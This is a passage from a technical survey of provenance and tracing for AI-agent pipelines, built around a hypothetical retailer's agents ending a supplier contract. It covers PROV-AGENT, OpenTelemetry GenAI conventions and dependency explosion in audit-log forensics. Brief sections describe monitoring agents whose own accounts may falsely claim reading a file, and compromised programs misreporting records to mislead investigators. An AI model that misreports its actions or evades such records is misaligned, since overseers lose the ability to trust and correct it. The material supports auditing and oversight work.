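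The retailer could use the same method to write to its supplier. A template might produce: "We ended your contract after an automated check against our policy. Of your 112 deliveries, 14 were late, and our limit is 10%." Every figure would be correct, and the supplier could trace each one to a record. But the message would omit the strike because the template took its figures from the summary. A developer who thought to query the collecting agent's output instead could include it.

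If the template listed everything that the notice agent used, the letter would name the email as a basis for the decision, but if it followed only derivations, the letter would omit the email unless somebody had recorded a derivation for it. The developer's choice of query would therefore decide what the supplier learned about the email, regardless of the email's real effect.

### Records that stop at the company's edge

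In the loan example, the trail for the applicant's credit history ends at a credit agency, so the applicant knows whom to contact but not how the agency compiled the history. A single team controlled each simulated pipeline, so neither project tested whether separate companies would share their records.

Requests for information about an automated system may be refused. Cobbe and colleagues mention an Australian case in which an applicant asked how an automated system had calculated rental subsidies. The applicant did not get the information because the system came from an outside supplier and was protected intellectual property.

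Services built on language models make this harder. *Position is Power* (2025) describes how each organization in the chain can add a system prompt, a set of instructions that the model receives along with the user's text. Each organization sees only its own additions and may not know that the others made any. The context that the retailer stored for its notice agent may therefore be incomplete if the host or the model's developer added instructions of their own. An expert who reran the agent from the retailer's copy might get a different result without knowing why.

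*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives further reasons why knowledge of risks fails to reach the organization that uses a system. Companies in the chain probably withhold some of it for commercial reasons. They may not realize that they have created a risk, or the risk may arise only when somebody combines their products. The supplier's case could be an example of the last reason, since a summarizing model and a policy agent that relies on summaries may each work as their makers intended, and the strike disappears only because the retailer connected them. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* suggests dividing responsibility according to each company's contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent the harm. To apply that test, a court would need records from every company in the chain.

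It may not even be clear which companies those are. According to *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026), researchers still have relatively little empirical documentation of how the organizations behind AI systems depend on one another.

Contracts offer a partial remedy. Singh and colleagues suggest that an organization could make access to provenance records a condition of using its data or services. Cobbe and colleagues similarly advise buyers to ensure they can audit a technology supplier or compel it to provide information. If the retailer had agreed to such terms with its host, it could now ask for the host's record of what the notice agent received, including any added instructions. Without such terms, the retailer and the lawyer must rely on the host to help willingly or on a court that can order it to.

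## PROV-AGENT: provenance for workflows run by AI agents

Even within one company, a pipeline's records may not fit together. Software for running AI agents often logs each agent's prompts and responses, while a separate system records which programs ran and which data they used. Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues (2025) extend PROV in *PROV-AGENT* so that both kinds of record share one graph. They work at Oak Ridge and Argonne, two US national laboratories where scientists run pipelines, which they call workflows, across instruments, cloud services and supercomputers.

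Keeping agent logs separate from workflow records makes it hard to trace an error from one agent to the next. If the retailer did this, its agent log would contain the summary that omitted the port strike, and its workflow record would show that a notice went out after a policy check. An engineer would have to work out by hand which summary the check had used. More logging would not help unless both records identified the summary in the same way.

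Earlier extensions of PROV covered related problems. ProvONE describes workflows, PROV-ML describes the training and evaluation of models, and PROV-DfA describes the actions of people who steer a workflow while it runs. Researchers had also extended PROV for multi-agent systems, but that work predates current AI agents, and Souza and colleagues found that it lacked the concepts central to these agents.

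### Prompts, model calls and tools as PROV classes

PROV-AGENT keeps PROV's three classes and adds more specific ones beneath them:

| PROV class | PROV-AGENT class | What it represents |
|---|---|---|
| Activity | `Campaign`, `Workflow`, `Task` | A group of related workflows, one workflow, and one step in it |
| Activity | `AgentTool` | One execution of a tool by an AI agent |
| Activity | `AIModelInvocation` | One call to a model |
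| PROV agent | `AIAgent` | The AI agent |
| Entity | `Prompt`, `ResponseData` | What the model received and what it returned |
| Entity | `AIModel` | The model's name, type, provider and settings |
| Entity | `DomainData` | The data that the work is about, such as delivery figures |
| Entity | `SchedulingData`, `TelemetryData` | Where a task ran, and how much processor and disk capacity it used |

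With these classes, the retailer could record the policy agent's check in more detail than before:

```
used(checking, summary)
used(checking, policy)
wasInformedBy(checking, modelCall)
wasAssociatedWith(checking, policyAgent, -)
wasGeneratedBy(finding, checking)
wasAttributedTo(finding, policyAgent)
used(modelCall, prompt)
used(modelCall, model)
wasGeneratedBy(response, modelCall)
wasAttributedTo(response, policyAgent)
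```

Here `checking` is an `AgentTool`, and the dash means that the record doesn't include a plan. The summary and the finding are `DomainData`, which ordinary tasks can also use and generate, so they connect the agent's activity to the rest of the pipeline. An auditor can follow the last four statements to the exact prompt that the model received and see that it didn't mention the strike. But none of the ten statements is a derivation, so they still don't establish which parts of the prompt affected the finding.

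### What a developer has to add

The records come from Flowcept, an open-source system that Souza and colleagues extended for this purpose. It can monitor some common tools, such as the experiment tracker MLflow, without changes to the application's code. For AI agents, it works with the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for AI applications to connect to outside tools and data. When an MCP server starts, Flowcept creates an `AIAgent` with an identifier and a name.

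The developer then adds a decorator, which is a line above a function that gives it extra behavior, and puts a wrapper around the model. For the policy agent, the code might look like this:

```python
@mcp.tool()
@agent_flowcept_task
def check_policy(summary, policy):
    prompt = build_prompt(summary, policy)
    llm = FlowceptLLM(ChatOpenAI(model="gpt-4o"))
    return llm.invoke(prompt)
```

When the function runs, Flowcept does the following:

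1. The decorator records the function's arguments, here the summary and the policy, as inputs.
2. The wrapper, `FlowceptLLM`, records the prompt, the response, and the model's name, provider and settings.
3. The decorator records the value that the function returns as its output.
4. Flowcept holds these messages in memory and sends them in batches to a central service, which converts them to a common format and stores them.

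*LLM Agents for Interactive Workflow Provenance* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) reproduces one such message from a chemistry task on a supercomputer. The message lists the molecular fragments and energies the task used, the bond energy it calculated, the machine it ran on, the processor load, and start and end times less than a tenth of a second apart.

The record can be incomplete for several reasons. According to Flowcept's *Provenance Capture Methods*, a decorated function runs normally but leaves no record if instrumentation is turned off in the settings. Developers can also write a handler that drops chosen arguments, which is useful for huge matrices but could also leave out an embarrassing email. In the documentation's example of an agent tool, the function fetches the conversation history from the server instead of receiving it as an argument. If the email reached the notice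 agent that way, it would not appear among the tool's recorded inputs, and only the wrapper around the model would capture it.

The stored link between a tool and a model call can also be less exact than the link in PROV-AGENT's data model. Flowcept's *Data Schemas* describes how the software expresses `wasInformedBy` through a shared agent identifier that marks all of an AI agent's tasks. If the policy agent checked forty suppliers in one morning, the identifier alone would not show which model call informed which check. Flowcept's *Task Data Schema* also lists fields for a task's parent and dependencies, which could hold the exact link if the software or the developer fills them in.

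Model versions are another weak point. PROV-AGENT can represent the version of a model or tool, but the first implementation stored only the agent's identifier and name, plus the model details from the wrapper. The retailer's scoring model changed the day before the notice. If the new version kept the old name and settings, the records would not show that the model had changed.

### An agent that controls a 3D printer

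The demonstration in *PROV-AGENT* concerns a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge, where researchers are investigating whether an AI agent can choose the control settings. The printer builds a part in layers, and the same steps repeat for each one:

1. Sensors on the printer collect data about the layer.
2. On a supercomputer, a physics model predicts the consequences of different choices for the upcoming layers.
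3. An analysis routine scores each choice.
4. The agent sends the scores to GPT-4o, along with its previous decisions and any guidance from the user, and picks one.

Each decision becomes an input to the next, and a print can have thousands of layers, so an early mistake can affect everything after it. The live connection between the sensors and the simulation was still under development, so Souza and colleagues ran their queries on a workflow that imitates the real one.

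| Query | What the graph returns |
|---|---|
| Where did a decision come from? | The scores and predictions the agent used, its previous decision, the sensor data and the experiment's setup |
| What did the agent decide for layer 2, what were the options, and what was the reasoning? | The decision, the scores and predictions, and the model's response |
| What prompt and response lay behind a surprising decision? | Both texts |
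| How did a decision influence later activities? | The chain of later decisions, up to the last layer |
| Where did an error originate, and how did it spread? | Backward, the model's response, the predictions and the sensor data; forward, the later results that depend on the decision |

The query about the surprising decision shows the benefit of a single graph. It traces the decision for layer 2 back to the tool execution that generated it, and from there to the model call with its prompt and response. But someone has to notice that the decision was wrong before they know to run this query.

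The search can't fully answer the last two queries. Like the auditor's trace back from the supplier's notice, it follows use and generation, so it finds whatever the decision could have affected. Since every decision feeds into the next, a search forward from layer 2 reaches all the later decisions, including any that would have been the same whatever was decided at layer 2. The "reasoning" in the query about layer 2 is whatever the model wrote in its response, which may not be what determined its choice.

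Souza and colleagues call the evaluation preliminary. They don't report how often the queries gave correct answers or how much time and storage recording adds. Flowcept's PyPI page describes its capture as low-overhead, also without figures. Recording could take a lot of storage for AI agents, because a full record of every prompt repeats the agent's growing context at each turn.

### Decisions by models that have no prompt

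Alnasir treats PROV-AGENT as one concrete way to record a model's decisions inside a workflow, but he wants something broader. A scientific workflow may depend on a classifier or a surrogate (a fast approximation of a simulation). These models take numbers as input and have no prompt or conversation to record, but their decisions can still depend on the model's exact saved state and on how the software prepared the data.

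He therefore argues for a general layer of decision provenance that links the model call, the rule and the resulting action to the later consequences. Suppose the retailer's scoring agent used an ordinary statistical model, and any supplier scoring below 40 went on to the policy agent. PROV-AGENT could record the scoring as a `Task` with its inputs and outputs. But it has no class for the threshold rule or for the action of forwarding the case, so a threshold hard-coded by a developer might not appear in the record. An auditor would see a score of 38 followed by a policy check and would have to guess how they were connected.

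The need is greatest in workflows that retrain their own model as they run. Two decisions made an hour apart may come from different versions of the model, and a record that gives only the model's name can't show whether a surprising choice resulted from a change in the model or in the data.

The layer is still a proposal, and it suits classifiers better than language models. For instance, the policy agent's rule is a passage in its prompt. The retailer can record that passage, but the record would not show whether the model applied it.

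### Which links a log can supply

Some links in a provenance graph come directly from logs, while others need a test or a judgment. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a survey of 71 works, define nine relations for the records of AI agents and group them by the kind of evidence each one requires:

| Relations | Evidence required |
|---|---|
| Use, generate, update | The log, although an update may need inference if the agent's memory doesn't number its versions |
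| Derive | A check that the content of one item is a transformation of another's |
| Trigger, depend on | Usually a replay, the removal of an input, or a method that tracks information as it flows |
| Support, contradict, invalidate | A comparison of what the items say, and for invalidation also their dates and authority |

PROV has no equivalent of support or contradiction, because it describes how things came about, not whether their contents agree. In the supplier's case, the email may have triggered the notice, but it does not support the finding that the supplier broke the policy. The strike data contradicts that finding, but it did not influence the policy agent, which never received it.

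Wang and colleagues advise organizations to log at the level of steps, because an ordinary step log already records use and generation, and finer logging can't produce evidence of dependence. They recommend spending the rest of the budget on the ability to replay runs and on people who judge, by an agreed standard, whether evidence supports a claim. By this reasoning, the retailer would gain less from more detailed logs than from being able to rerun its notice agent without the email.

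They also found no mention of tamper protection in the descriptions of PROV-AGENT and similar systems, so a reader has to trust whoever holds the record. Their sample is not exhaustive, and they classified the systems without an independent second coder.

### Authority, documents and an agent's own account

Other work from 2026 focuses on parts of a decision that PROV-AGENT covers in little detail, such as who authorized it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points to PROV's existing `actedOnBehalfOf` relation, which can be followed to recover the full chain of delegation. It also warns that a workflow with dozens of calls and thousands of retrieved documents produces a graph that takes a lot of computation to query while an agent is running. It suggests keeping full records for risky actions, which would presumably include ending a contract, and summaries for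 the rest.

A delegation statement in PROV is only an assertion, however. *HDP* (Human Delegation Provenance, 2026) adds cryptographic evidence. Its token records who gave the authorization and its scope, and each AI agent in the chain adds a signed entry, which any recipient can check with the issuer's public key. The supplier's lawyer could use such a token to check whether the manager had authorized the pipeline to end contracts or only to review them, but not to find out why the pipeline ended this one.

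Two other schemes record what goes into a decision. *ContextNest* (2026) tracks which documents informed an AI interaction, who wrote them, and whether anyone has altered them since. *LLMography* (2026) covers work that a person does with a language model, including the person's corrections and the suggestions they rejected. Rejected suggestions are valuable evidence of why someone chose an option, because they show the alternatives. The retailer's pipeline had no person in it, so it had no such rejections to record.

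In *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), the agent writes its own account of its plans, reasoning steps and verdict. Three separate programs intercept its tool calls, shell commands and file changes, and after the session another process scores how well the two records match. This could expose an agent that claimed to have read a file it never opened, but not one that gave a false reason for something it did, because none of the three programs observes reasons.

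*Agent libOS* (2026) describes a more cautious system that links the records of model calls, tools, human decisions and outside services, and flags missing required evidence. The paper does not claim that the links explain an action. If the retailer's record had no entry for the notice agent's inputs, such a flag would show the lawyer the gap, which plain PROV would not reveal.

These schemes don't share a format, so an organization that adopted several could again have to match records by hand. *ProvCards* (2026) still lists this among the main problems of scientific workflows: components capture provenance independently, in different formats and at different levels of detail, with no explicit mechanism for persistently identifying the resulting fragments or combining them later.

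## OpenTelemetry and the tracing tools in everyday use

PROV-AGENT and related schemes come mostly from research. Engineers who keep software running usually rely on tracing tools, which they adopted to find slow or failing requests and now also use for AI agents. If the retailer has any record of how its pipeline ended the contract, that record is probably a trace from one of these tools.

Many tracing tools accept data in the format of OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that supplies code for recording what programs do and a common format for sending the results to analysis software. In May 2026, the project reached "graduated" status, the Cloud Native Computing Foundation's highest level of maturity, according to *Open Source Hub*, a news page from Datadog, which sells monitoring software. OpenTelemetry's conventions for AI agents are much less settled.

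### Spans and trace context

A trace in OpenTelemetry consists of spans. A span records one timed operation, such as a model call or a tool call, and contains:

- the identifier of the trace, which all spans in the same trace share
- the span's own identifier
- the identifier of its parent, usually the operation that started this one
- a start time and an end time
- a name, and a status that can mark an error
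- attributes, which are named values such as the name of a model

The span at the top of the tree has no parent. Every other span contains its parent's ID, so software can rebuild the tree even if the spans arrive out of order from different machines.

Inside one program, the tracing library keeps track of the current span. When the program calls a service on another machine, it also has to send the identifiers, which engineers call the trace context. A W3C standard, Trace Context, defines a header for this purpose that travels with a web request:

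```
traceparent: 00-7c1e4b9a2f6d4835a0b3c8d7e6f51234-5a9b3c7d1e2f4a68-01
```

The four parts are the version of the format, the identifier of the trace, the identifier of the calling span, and a flag that is 01 if the caller may have recorded the trace. When the retailer calls the notice agent, which another company hosts, the header works as follows:

1. The retailer's software starts a span for the call and puts the identifiers in the header.
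2. The host's software reads the header and starts its own span, with the same trace identifier and the retailer's span as its parent.
3. Each company sends its spans to whatever storage it uses.

The retailer gets a complete tree only if the host reads the header and shares its spans. If the host ignores the header, its spans form a separate trace with no link to the retailer's.

### What the conventions record about a model call

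Two companies could both use OpenTelemetry and still describe a model call in incompatible ways, for example by storing the model's name under different labels. The project therefore publishes semantic conventions, which are agreed names and meanings for spans and attributes. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* lists these operations, among others:

| Operation | What the span covers |
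|---|---|
| `chat` | One call to a model in the form of a conversation |
| `retrieval` | A search for documents |
| `execute_tool` | One execution of a tool |
| `create_agent` | The creation of an AI agent, usually on a remote service |
| `invoke_agent` | One run of an AI agent |
| `invoke_workflow` | One run of a workflow |

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* gives a requirement level to each field recorded for a single model call. Recording software should fill in Recommended fields by default where it can, but Opt-In fields only if the user asks for them.

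| Field | Content | Level |
|---|---|---|
| `gen_ai.operation.name`, `gen_ai.provider.name` | The kind of operation and the provider | Required |
| `gen_ai.request.model` | The model that the application asked for, such as `gpt-4` | Required if available |
| `gen_ai.response.model` | The model that answered, such as `gpt-4-0613` | Recommended |
| `gen_ai.usage.input_tokens`, `gen_ai.usage.output_tokens` | The length of the input and the output | Recommended |
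| `gen_ai.system_instructions` | Instructions sent separately from the conversation | Opt-In |
| `gen_ai.input.messages`, `gen_ai.output.messages` | The conversation so far and the model's answer | Opt-In |
| `gen_ai.tool.definitions` | The tools available to the model | Opt-In |

Under these defaults, the retailer's trace would contain no prompts or outputs. It would show that the policy agent called a model, how long the call took and how many tokens it used, but not the summary that left out the port strike. OpenTelemetry warns that prompts and outputs are likely to contain sensitive information, including personal data, and advises against recording tool definitions by default because they can be large. Individual tools may have different defaults.

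Even with content capture turned on, a trace may not include every message in full, because the conventions allow recording software to filter or truncate messages. The software may also put the content in a separate event, a time-stamped record outside the span. Not every programming language supports these events yet, according to *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026), an article from TrueFoundry, which sells a gateway for model calls. An organization can also store the events apart from the trace and delete them sooner, which protects personal data but may leave an investigator with the tree of spans and none of the message text.

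The provider's name is only the recording software's best guess, because many companies offer their models through an interface that imitates OpenAI's. Token counts can help reveal additions to a prompt. If the retailer kept a prompt of 900 tokens and the span records 1,400, somebody may have added 500 tokens of instructions before it reached the model, although the retailer would first have to rule out tool definitions and differences in how the two counts were made.

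### A standard still in development

OpenTelemetry labels all of these conventions "Development", which means that names and meanings can still change. Greptime (2026), a database company, lists changes related to generative AI in each release from version 1.37 to version 1.41:

| Version | Main changes |
|---|---|
| 1.37 | A new structure for the conversation history, and `gen_ai.provider.name` in place of `gen_ai.system` |
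| 1.38 | An event for evaluation results, and more detail about tools |
| 1.39 | Conventions for MCP |
| 1.40 | A span for document retrieval |
| 1.41 | A span for whole workflows, and separate agent spans for remote services and for agents in the same program |

In June 2026, version 1.42 moved the generative AI conventions to their own repository, Datadog's *OpenTelemetry News* (2026) reports. According to Wang, that repository still had no official release on 21 August, although it already described further operations for planning and agent memory.

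Because of these changes, old and new names are in use at the same time. To avoid breaking existing systems, OpenTelemetry tells developers whose software follows version 1.36 or earlier to keep using the old names by default and offer the newer ones as an option. If the retailer upgraded one agent's software and not another's, its trace could list the provider under `gen_ai.system` in one span and `gen_ai.provider.name` in the next. In a blog post about monitoring AI agents, *Day 29｜展望：OpenTelemetry GenAI 語意慣例的下一步與生態系演進*, Fngi (2026) points out that a dashboard that filters on one name can then silently omit part of the data. An auditor who searches for a provider's calls under only one name could miss some of them in the same way.

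### The supplier's contract as a span tree

Suppose the retailer uses the names from version 1.41 and the host shares its spans. The trace of the run that ended the contract might look like this, with times in seconds:

```
Span                                     Start   Duration
invoke_workflow supplier_review            0.0       41.3
├─ invoke_agent collecting_agent           0.0       12.0
│  ├─ chat model-a                         0.1        3.0
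│  ├─ execute_tool query_deliveries        3.2        1.5
│  └─ chat model-a                         4.8        7.0
├─ invoke_agent summarizing_agent         12.1        6.0
│  └─ chat model-a                        12.2        5.8
├─ invoke_agent scoring_agent             18.2        4.0
│  └─ chat supplier-score                 18.3        3.8
├─ invoke_agent policy_agent              22.3        7.0
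│  └─ chat model-a                        22.4        6.8
└─ invoke_agent notice_agent              29.4       11.8
   ├─ chat model-b                        29.5        2.5
   ├─ execute_tool read_notes             32.1        0.2
   ├─ chat model-b                        32.4        8.0
   └─ execute_tool send_notice            40.5        0.6
```

The span for the policy agent's model call would contain roughly the following if the retailer left content capture off:

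```
trace_id        7c1e4b9a2f6d4835a0b3c8d7e6f51234
span_id         b2d84c6e0f1a7395
parent_span_id  91f3a5c7d8e20b46
name            chat model-a
gen_ai.operation.name       chat
gen_ai.provider.name        example_ai
gen_ai.request.model        model-a
gen_ai.response.model       model-a-2026-08-01
gen_ai.usage.input_tokens   1840
gen_ai.usage.output_tokens  212
```

The trace shows that the policy agent called its model once and used no tools, so it made no further query about the deliveries. The notice agent read some notes before it sent the notice, and no step in the trace records a person's approval. The whole review took 41 seconds.

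None of the spans has an error status, because every operation ran as programmed. Snowflake, a data company that sells trace storage and analysis, notes that an agent can finish a request without an error and still retrieve the wrong information. An engineer looking only for failed spans would never open this trace. An evaluation score could draw attention to it, and OpenTelemetry has an event for attaching such scores to a model's output. But another program has to produce the score, and one that checks only the numbers in the summary would find no errors.

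If the host did not share its spans, the last branch would end at `invoke_agent notice_agent`. OpenTelemetry originally listed the responding model among that span's fields, but release 1.41 dropped it from the remote-agent form of the span. The retailer would then have at most the name of the model it requested, and no entry for the notes.

### Data without a parent link

A parent link usually identifies the operation that started another one, not the source of its data. The summarizing agent and the policy agent both have the workflow as their parent, so no link connects them, even though the policy agent's finding depended on the summary. The tree shows only that one agent finished before the other began. PROV can express the missing connection as `used(checking, summary)`, but an auditor who has only the spans must reconstruct it from the pipeline's code or, if content capture was enabled,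 by finding the summary's text in the policy agent's prompt.

Data that passes through a file, database or shared memory is harder to follow. Suppose another of the retailer's pipelines sorts incoming mail, and three days before the review it saved to a shared store of notes the email asking for fewer suppliers. The notice agent then fetched the email with `read_notes`. The span for that call is in the review's trace, but the span that saved the email is in a trace from three days earlier, and no parent link joins them. The store keeps the email but may not record which run saved it.

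Developers can bridge such a gap with a span link, a reference from one span to another that isn't its parent and may be in a different trace. The mail-sorting pipeline would have to save its trace and span identifiers with the email, and the software behind `read_notes` would have to copy them into a link. Developers have to build this for each shared store.

The conventions also include a conversation identifier, which helps when one exchange with an agent produces several traces. Honeycomb, another monitoring company, groups spans in its display only if each one has this identifier. In the supplier's case, the identifier would connect the mail sorting to the review only if the developers had treated them as one conversation.

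### Runs that nobody kept

OpenTelemetry's standard libraries keep every trace unless a developer turns on sampling, which keeps only some traces to save money. Snowflake claims that teams often resort to sampling for AI agents because the agents' traces contain more and larger spans than those of ordinary software. Snowflake gives no figures, and it sells a product meant to address the problem.

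Under head sampling, software decides at the start of a run whether to keep its trace. According to the conventions, developers should supply five fields early enough for this decision: the operation, the provider, the requested model, and the server's address and port. None of these fields describes the outcome. If the retailer kept a random 10% of its traces this way, it would have a 90% chance of losing the trace of the run that ended the contract. If it sampled the mail-sorting pipeline independently at the same rate, the chance of having both traces would be 1%.

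Tail sampling selects which traces to keep after they are complete. The retailer could keep every trace that contains a `send_notice` span and discard most of the others, but it would have to hold all spans in memory until each run ends. This would preserve the trace of the review, but probably not that of the mail-sorting run three days earlier, because nobody could have known then that it would matter.

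An absent trace can also mean that the recording failed. OpenTelemetry (2026) warns in a blog post that an empty dashboard looks the same whether nothing happened or the system stopped reporting. If the retailer tells the supplier's lawyer that no span records the email being read and so no agent read it, the lawyer should ask whether the recording was working, what share of traces the retailer kept, and whether the software recorded reads from the store.

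### Names that stay the same while their contents change

Many providers offer a model under an alias, a name that points to whichever version is current. In OpenTelemetry's example, an application that requests `gpt-4` may get a response from `gpt-4-0613`. The conventions record both names, so an auditor can detect a version change that the application's code would not reveal.

The second name is useful only if it changes when the model does. If the retailer had kept the name `supplier-score` after the scoring model's update, neither field would show the change, and nor would the model name in Flowcept's records. OpenTelemetry's guidance is to give a custom model a more specific name than the model it is based on. This distinguishes the retailer's model from other companies' models, but it doesn't show whether a record refers to last week's version or this week's. The retailer would need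 to include a version number or a hash (a short code calculated from the files) in the name. It could then identify the version, though that wouldn't ensure it could run the version again.

System prompts and documents can also change while keeping the same name. The conventions have a field for an AI agent's version, but the developer has to fill it in and decide what counts as a new version. If a manager edits the notice agent's instructions in a web form, the version may stay at 1.0.0. The fields for a model call have no version number for the instructions, but they do include the text itself if somebody has turned on recording for it. The exact text is better evidence than a version number.

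An agent span can include the identifier of a data source. From this, an auditor could learn that the policy agent consulted the retailer's collection of policies, but not which edition of the policy the collection held that morning. If the retailer has since added the exception for port strikes, a later reader might conclude that the agent ignored a rule that did not yet exist. Recording the retrieved passage in the prompt would prevent this mistake, as would storing each edition separately and writing its number in the span as an extra attribute.

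### Recording in the application, at a gateway or at the provider

Tools differ in what they record partly because they observe the agent from different places. OpenTelemetry's *AI Agent Observability* explains that some agent frameworks, the ready-made software developers use to build agents, produce spans themselves, while others need an outside library. OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026) reports that supporting each new framework takes substantial engineering time, and describes tests of whether a team of AI agents can do much of this work under engineers' review.

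Libraries that claim to produce OpenTelemetry data differ in how closely they follow its conventions. *OpenTelemetry GenAI in the wild* (Groves, 2026) ranks these libraries and reports that Langfuse and OpenInference use their own field names by default and convert data that arrives under the standard names. OpenLIT follows the conventions closely, but it writes tool calls as attributes of the parent span instead of giving each call its own span. In the supplier's trace, `read_notes` would then have no start time of its own and no identifier for a span link to point to. Even OpenTelemetry's own Python libraries still used names from around version 1.28 unless the user chose otherwise.

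Groves works for Datadog, which competes with some of these products, and his May 2026 slides don't describe a test procedure. His advice to inspect the raw spans is still sensible. He adds that many companies write their own recording code, which ranges from perfect to wildly inaccurate.

A gateway, a server that forwards an organization's model calls, needs less work from developers. Snowflake's *Full-Stack Agent Tracing with Cortex AI Gateway* claims that its product records every model call and MCP tool call that passes through it, including calls from uninstrumented scripts. Wang explains that a gateway does not record planning, document retrieval and tool use that happen inside the application, or any calls that bypass it. TrueFoundry's gateway has a setting that removes prompts and outputs from exported spans but keeps token counts, timings and model names.

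Model providers have begun to supply traces as well. Smith (2026) reports in *Claude Platform Now Sends Agent Traces Straight to Your Observability Stack* that Anthropic added OpenTelemetry export to its developer platform as a public beta in October 2026. Developers can send traces from Anthropic's model interface and hosted agents to the tools they already use.

Where a trace is recorded affects whether it shows the email's source. If the host's code read the note from a file and pasted it into the prompt, a gateway with content capture would record the email in the prompt, but not the file it came from. A library inside the application could record the file if the developers had created a span for reading it.

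## Dependency explosion in provenance graphs

If the retailer's traces had captured everything, including the file that held the email, the supplier's lawyer would have the opposite problem, because every input would look relevant. In a dependency explosion, a provenance graph grows until almost everything in it appears to depend on almost everything before it. Security researchers encountered this problem long before language-model agents existed, when they tried to trace break-ins through operating system audit logs.

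### Tracing an intrusion backward

An audit log records the requests that running programs, known as processes, make to the operating system, such as to read a file, open a network connection or start another process. An investigator who finds a suspicious file can search this log for whatever could have affected the file. BackTracker, a system from 2003, automated this search. In *SoK* (2023), a critical review of the field, Inam, Chen and colleagues call it the first demonstration of provenance as a way to investigate intrusions.

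Suppose an administrator discovers that somebody has changed the password file, and the log contains five events:

```
time 1   browser reads from site A
time 2   browser writes the file "setup"
time 3   browser reads from site B
time 4   shell starts a process from the file "setup"
time 5   the setup process changes the password file
```

BackTracker reads the log from the latest event to the earliest and adds whatever could have affected something already in the graph:

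1. At time 5, the setup process changed the password file, so it joins the graph.
2. At time 4, that process came from the shell and the file "setup", so both join.
3. At time 3, the browser read from site B. Nothing in the graph depends on the browser yet, so the search moves on.
4. At time 2, the browser wrote "setup" before the shell ran it, so the browser joins.
5. At time 1, the browser read from site A before it wrote the file, so site A joins.

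The search excludes site B because the browser contacted it too late to affect the file. In one real attack on a machine the researchers had set up as bait, the search kept 9,825 of about 1.2 million events in a day's log. Filters then reduced these to 28. One filter ignored the file that lists current logins, because each new login reads and writes it and so appears to depend on all the earlier ones. Those dependencies are real, so if an attacker had used one, the filter would have hidden it.

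### Why a long-running program breaks the search

The search treats a process as a single item, so anything a process writes may depend on anything it has already read. A process that reads 200 files and then writes 50 has 200 × 50 = 10,000 possible dependencies. If each output came from four of the files, only 200 of those dependencies would be real. The order of reads and writes can rule out only some of the false ones. If the process had read four files before each write, there would still be 4 + 8 + … + 200 = 5,100 possible dependencies.

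*ProGQL* (2025), which describes a query system for these graphs, attributes the explosion to this reliance on the order of events. The resulting graphs can be too large to read. According to *A Benign Activity Extraction Method for Malignant Activity Identification using Data Provenance* (2025), a graph can exceed a million edges (links), while technical managers in one survey wanted about 10 to 100.

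*High Accuracy Attack Provenance via Binary-based Execution Partition* (Lee, Zhang and Xu, 2013) gives a realistic example. Over 29 minutes, a user visits 11 websites and receives 14 emails, one of which contains a malicious link. When the user clicks it, the browser downloads a program that opens a back door. An administrator who later traces the program's origin reaches the browser and then 225 network connections, any of which could have been the source. Choosing the connection closest in time to the download would have wrongly pointed to Google. The browser displayed pages and saved files in separate threads, so activity from 21 harmless connections came between the malicious page and the file.

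### Splitting a process into units

Lee and colleagues examined 94 long-running programs, including web servers, browsers and email clients, and found that all of them spend their time in loops that handle one request or event after another. Their system, BEEP, divides a process into smaller units, one for each pass through such a loop. It finds the loops by observing the program during a few training runs, then modifies the program to log the start of each unit. Because one unit may leave a task in memory for another to finish, BEEP also logs those handovers.

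In the browser example, this reduced the graph from 354 edges to 23 and identified the right email. For 100 files chosen at random from a day's normal use, the average graph shrank from 786 edges to 67. The modified programs ran less than 1.4% slower, and their logs grew by 12% on average, though by 37% for Firefox.

Dividing a process's execution in the wrong places can be worse than not dividing it at all. An earlier method split execution at each network read, which reduced the browser graph to 145 edges but also removed the path to the malicious email. BEEP could make a similar mistake if its training runs missed a handover, although Lee and colleagues found that smaller training sets made little difference in the five programs they tested. When BEEP meets a program it was not trained on, or one with deliberately obscured code, it treats the whole process as one unit.

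*MPI* (2017) avoids training by having people mark the program's high-level tasks, such as browser tabs, in the source code. It reports cleaner graphs and lower overhead than BEEP. Both approaches depend on the program reporting its units accurately. Inam and colleagues cite research in which a compromised program misreports unit boundaries to mislead investigators.

### Following the data itself

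Investigators can also track data as it moves through a program's memory. They mark the bytes that arrive from a website, copy the mark whenever the program copies or calculates with those bytes, and check which marks reach the output file. The 2020 survey *Threat Detection and Investigation with System-level Provenance Graphs* concludes that only finer data collection of some kind addresses the cause of the explosion, and that other remedies merely reduce it.

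Detailed tracking can slow a machine excessively because the software has to follow an enormous number of small operations. Lee and colleagues note that one such system needs special hardware to avoid this slowdown. Another option is to record enough to replay the whole machine, then do the detailed tracking only after an incident.

Simple versions of this tracking can miss an influence that involves no copying. Suppose a program reads a yes-or-no setting and then writes one of two fixed messages. The setting determines which message is written, but the message contains none of the setting's bytes. Tracking such choices would catch this case but would also add many more dependencies.

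### Removing redundant records

Audit logs can grow by gigabytes a day on a single machine, and companies sometimes delete them within days, before anyone has noticed an intrusion. Researchers have therefore looked for records that an investigator could do without. Inam and colleagues rebuilt eight of these methods and tested them on four public sets of Linux logs from a US defense research program. They include the following:

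| Method | What it removes | What an investigator may lose |
|---|---|---|
| LogGC | Temporary files and other dead ends | In its original form, closed network connections, which could be evidence of data theft |
| CPR | Repeated events with no new input between them | Little beyond the number of repeats |
| S-DPR | Events not needed to find everything an item could depend on | Direct links between particular items |
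| PCAR | Repeats during bursts of activity, even with new input between them | The order of events |
| LogApprox | Detail about routine file use, by merging similar files | Which file in a directory was involved |

S-DPR removed the most, at 87.3%. Applying all eight methods together removed only 90.7%, because they mostly targeted the same records. Performance also depended heavily on the machine. S-DPR removed 96% of Firefox's events in one set of logs and 21% in another. Inam and colleagues also found that methods that removed more tended to make automatic detection of unusual behavior less accurate.

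These savings are mainly in storage. S-DPR is designed to preserve everything an item could depend on, so a file that appeared to depend on 200 inputs still appears to after pruning. Pruning also can't repair a log that was already wrong. Kimm, Mishra and Sekar warn that provenance from audit logs may be incomplete or contain errors because of gaps in recording or faulty dependency tracking.

### Ranking paths by how unusual they are

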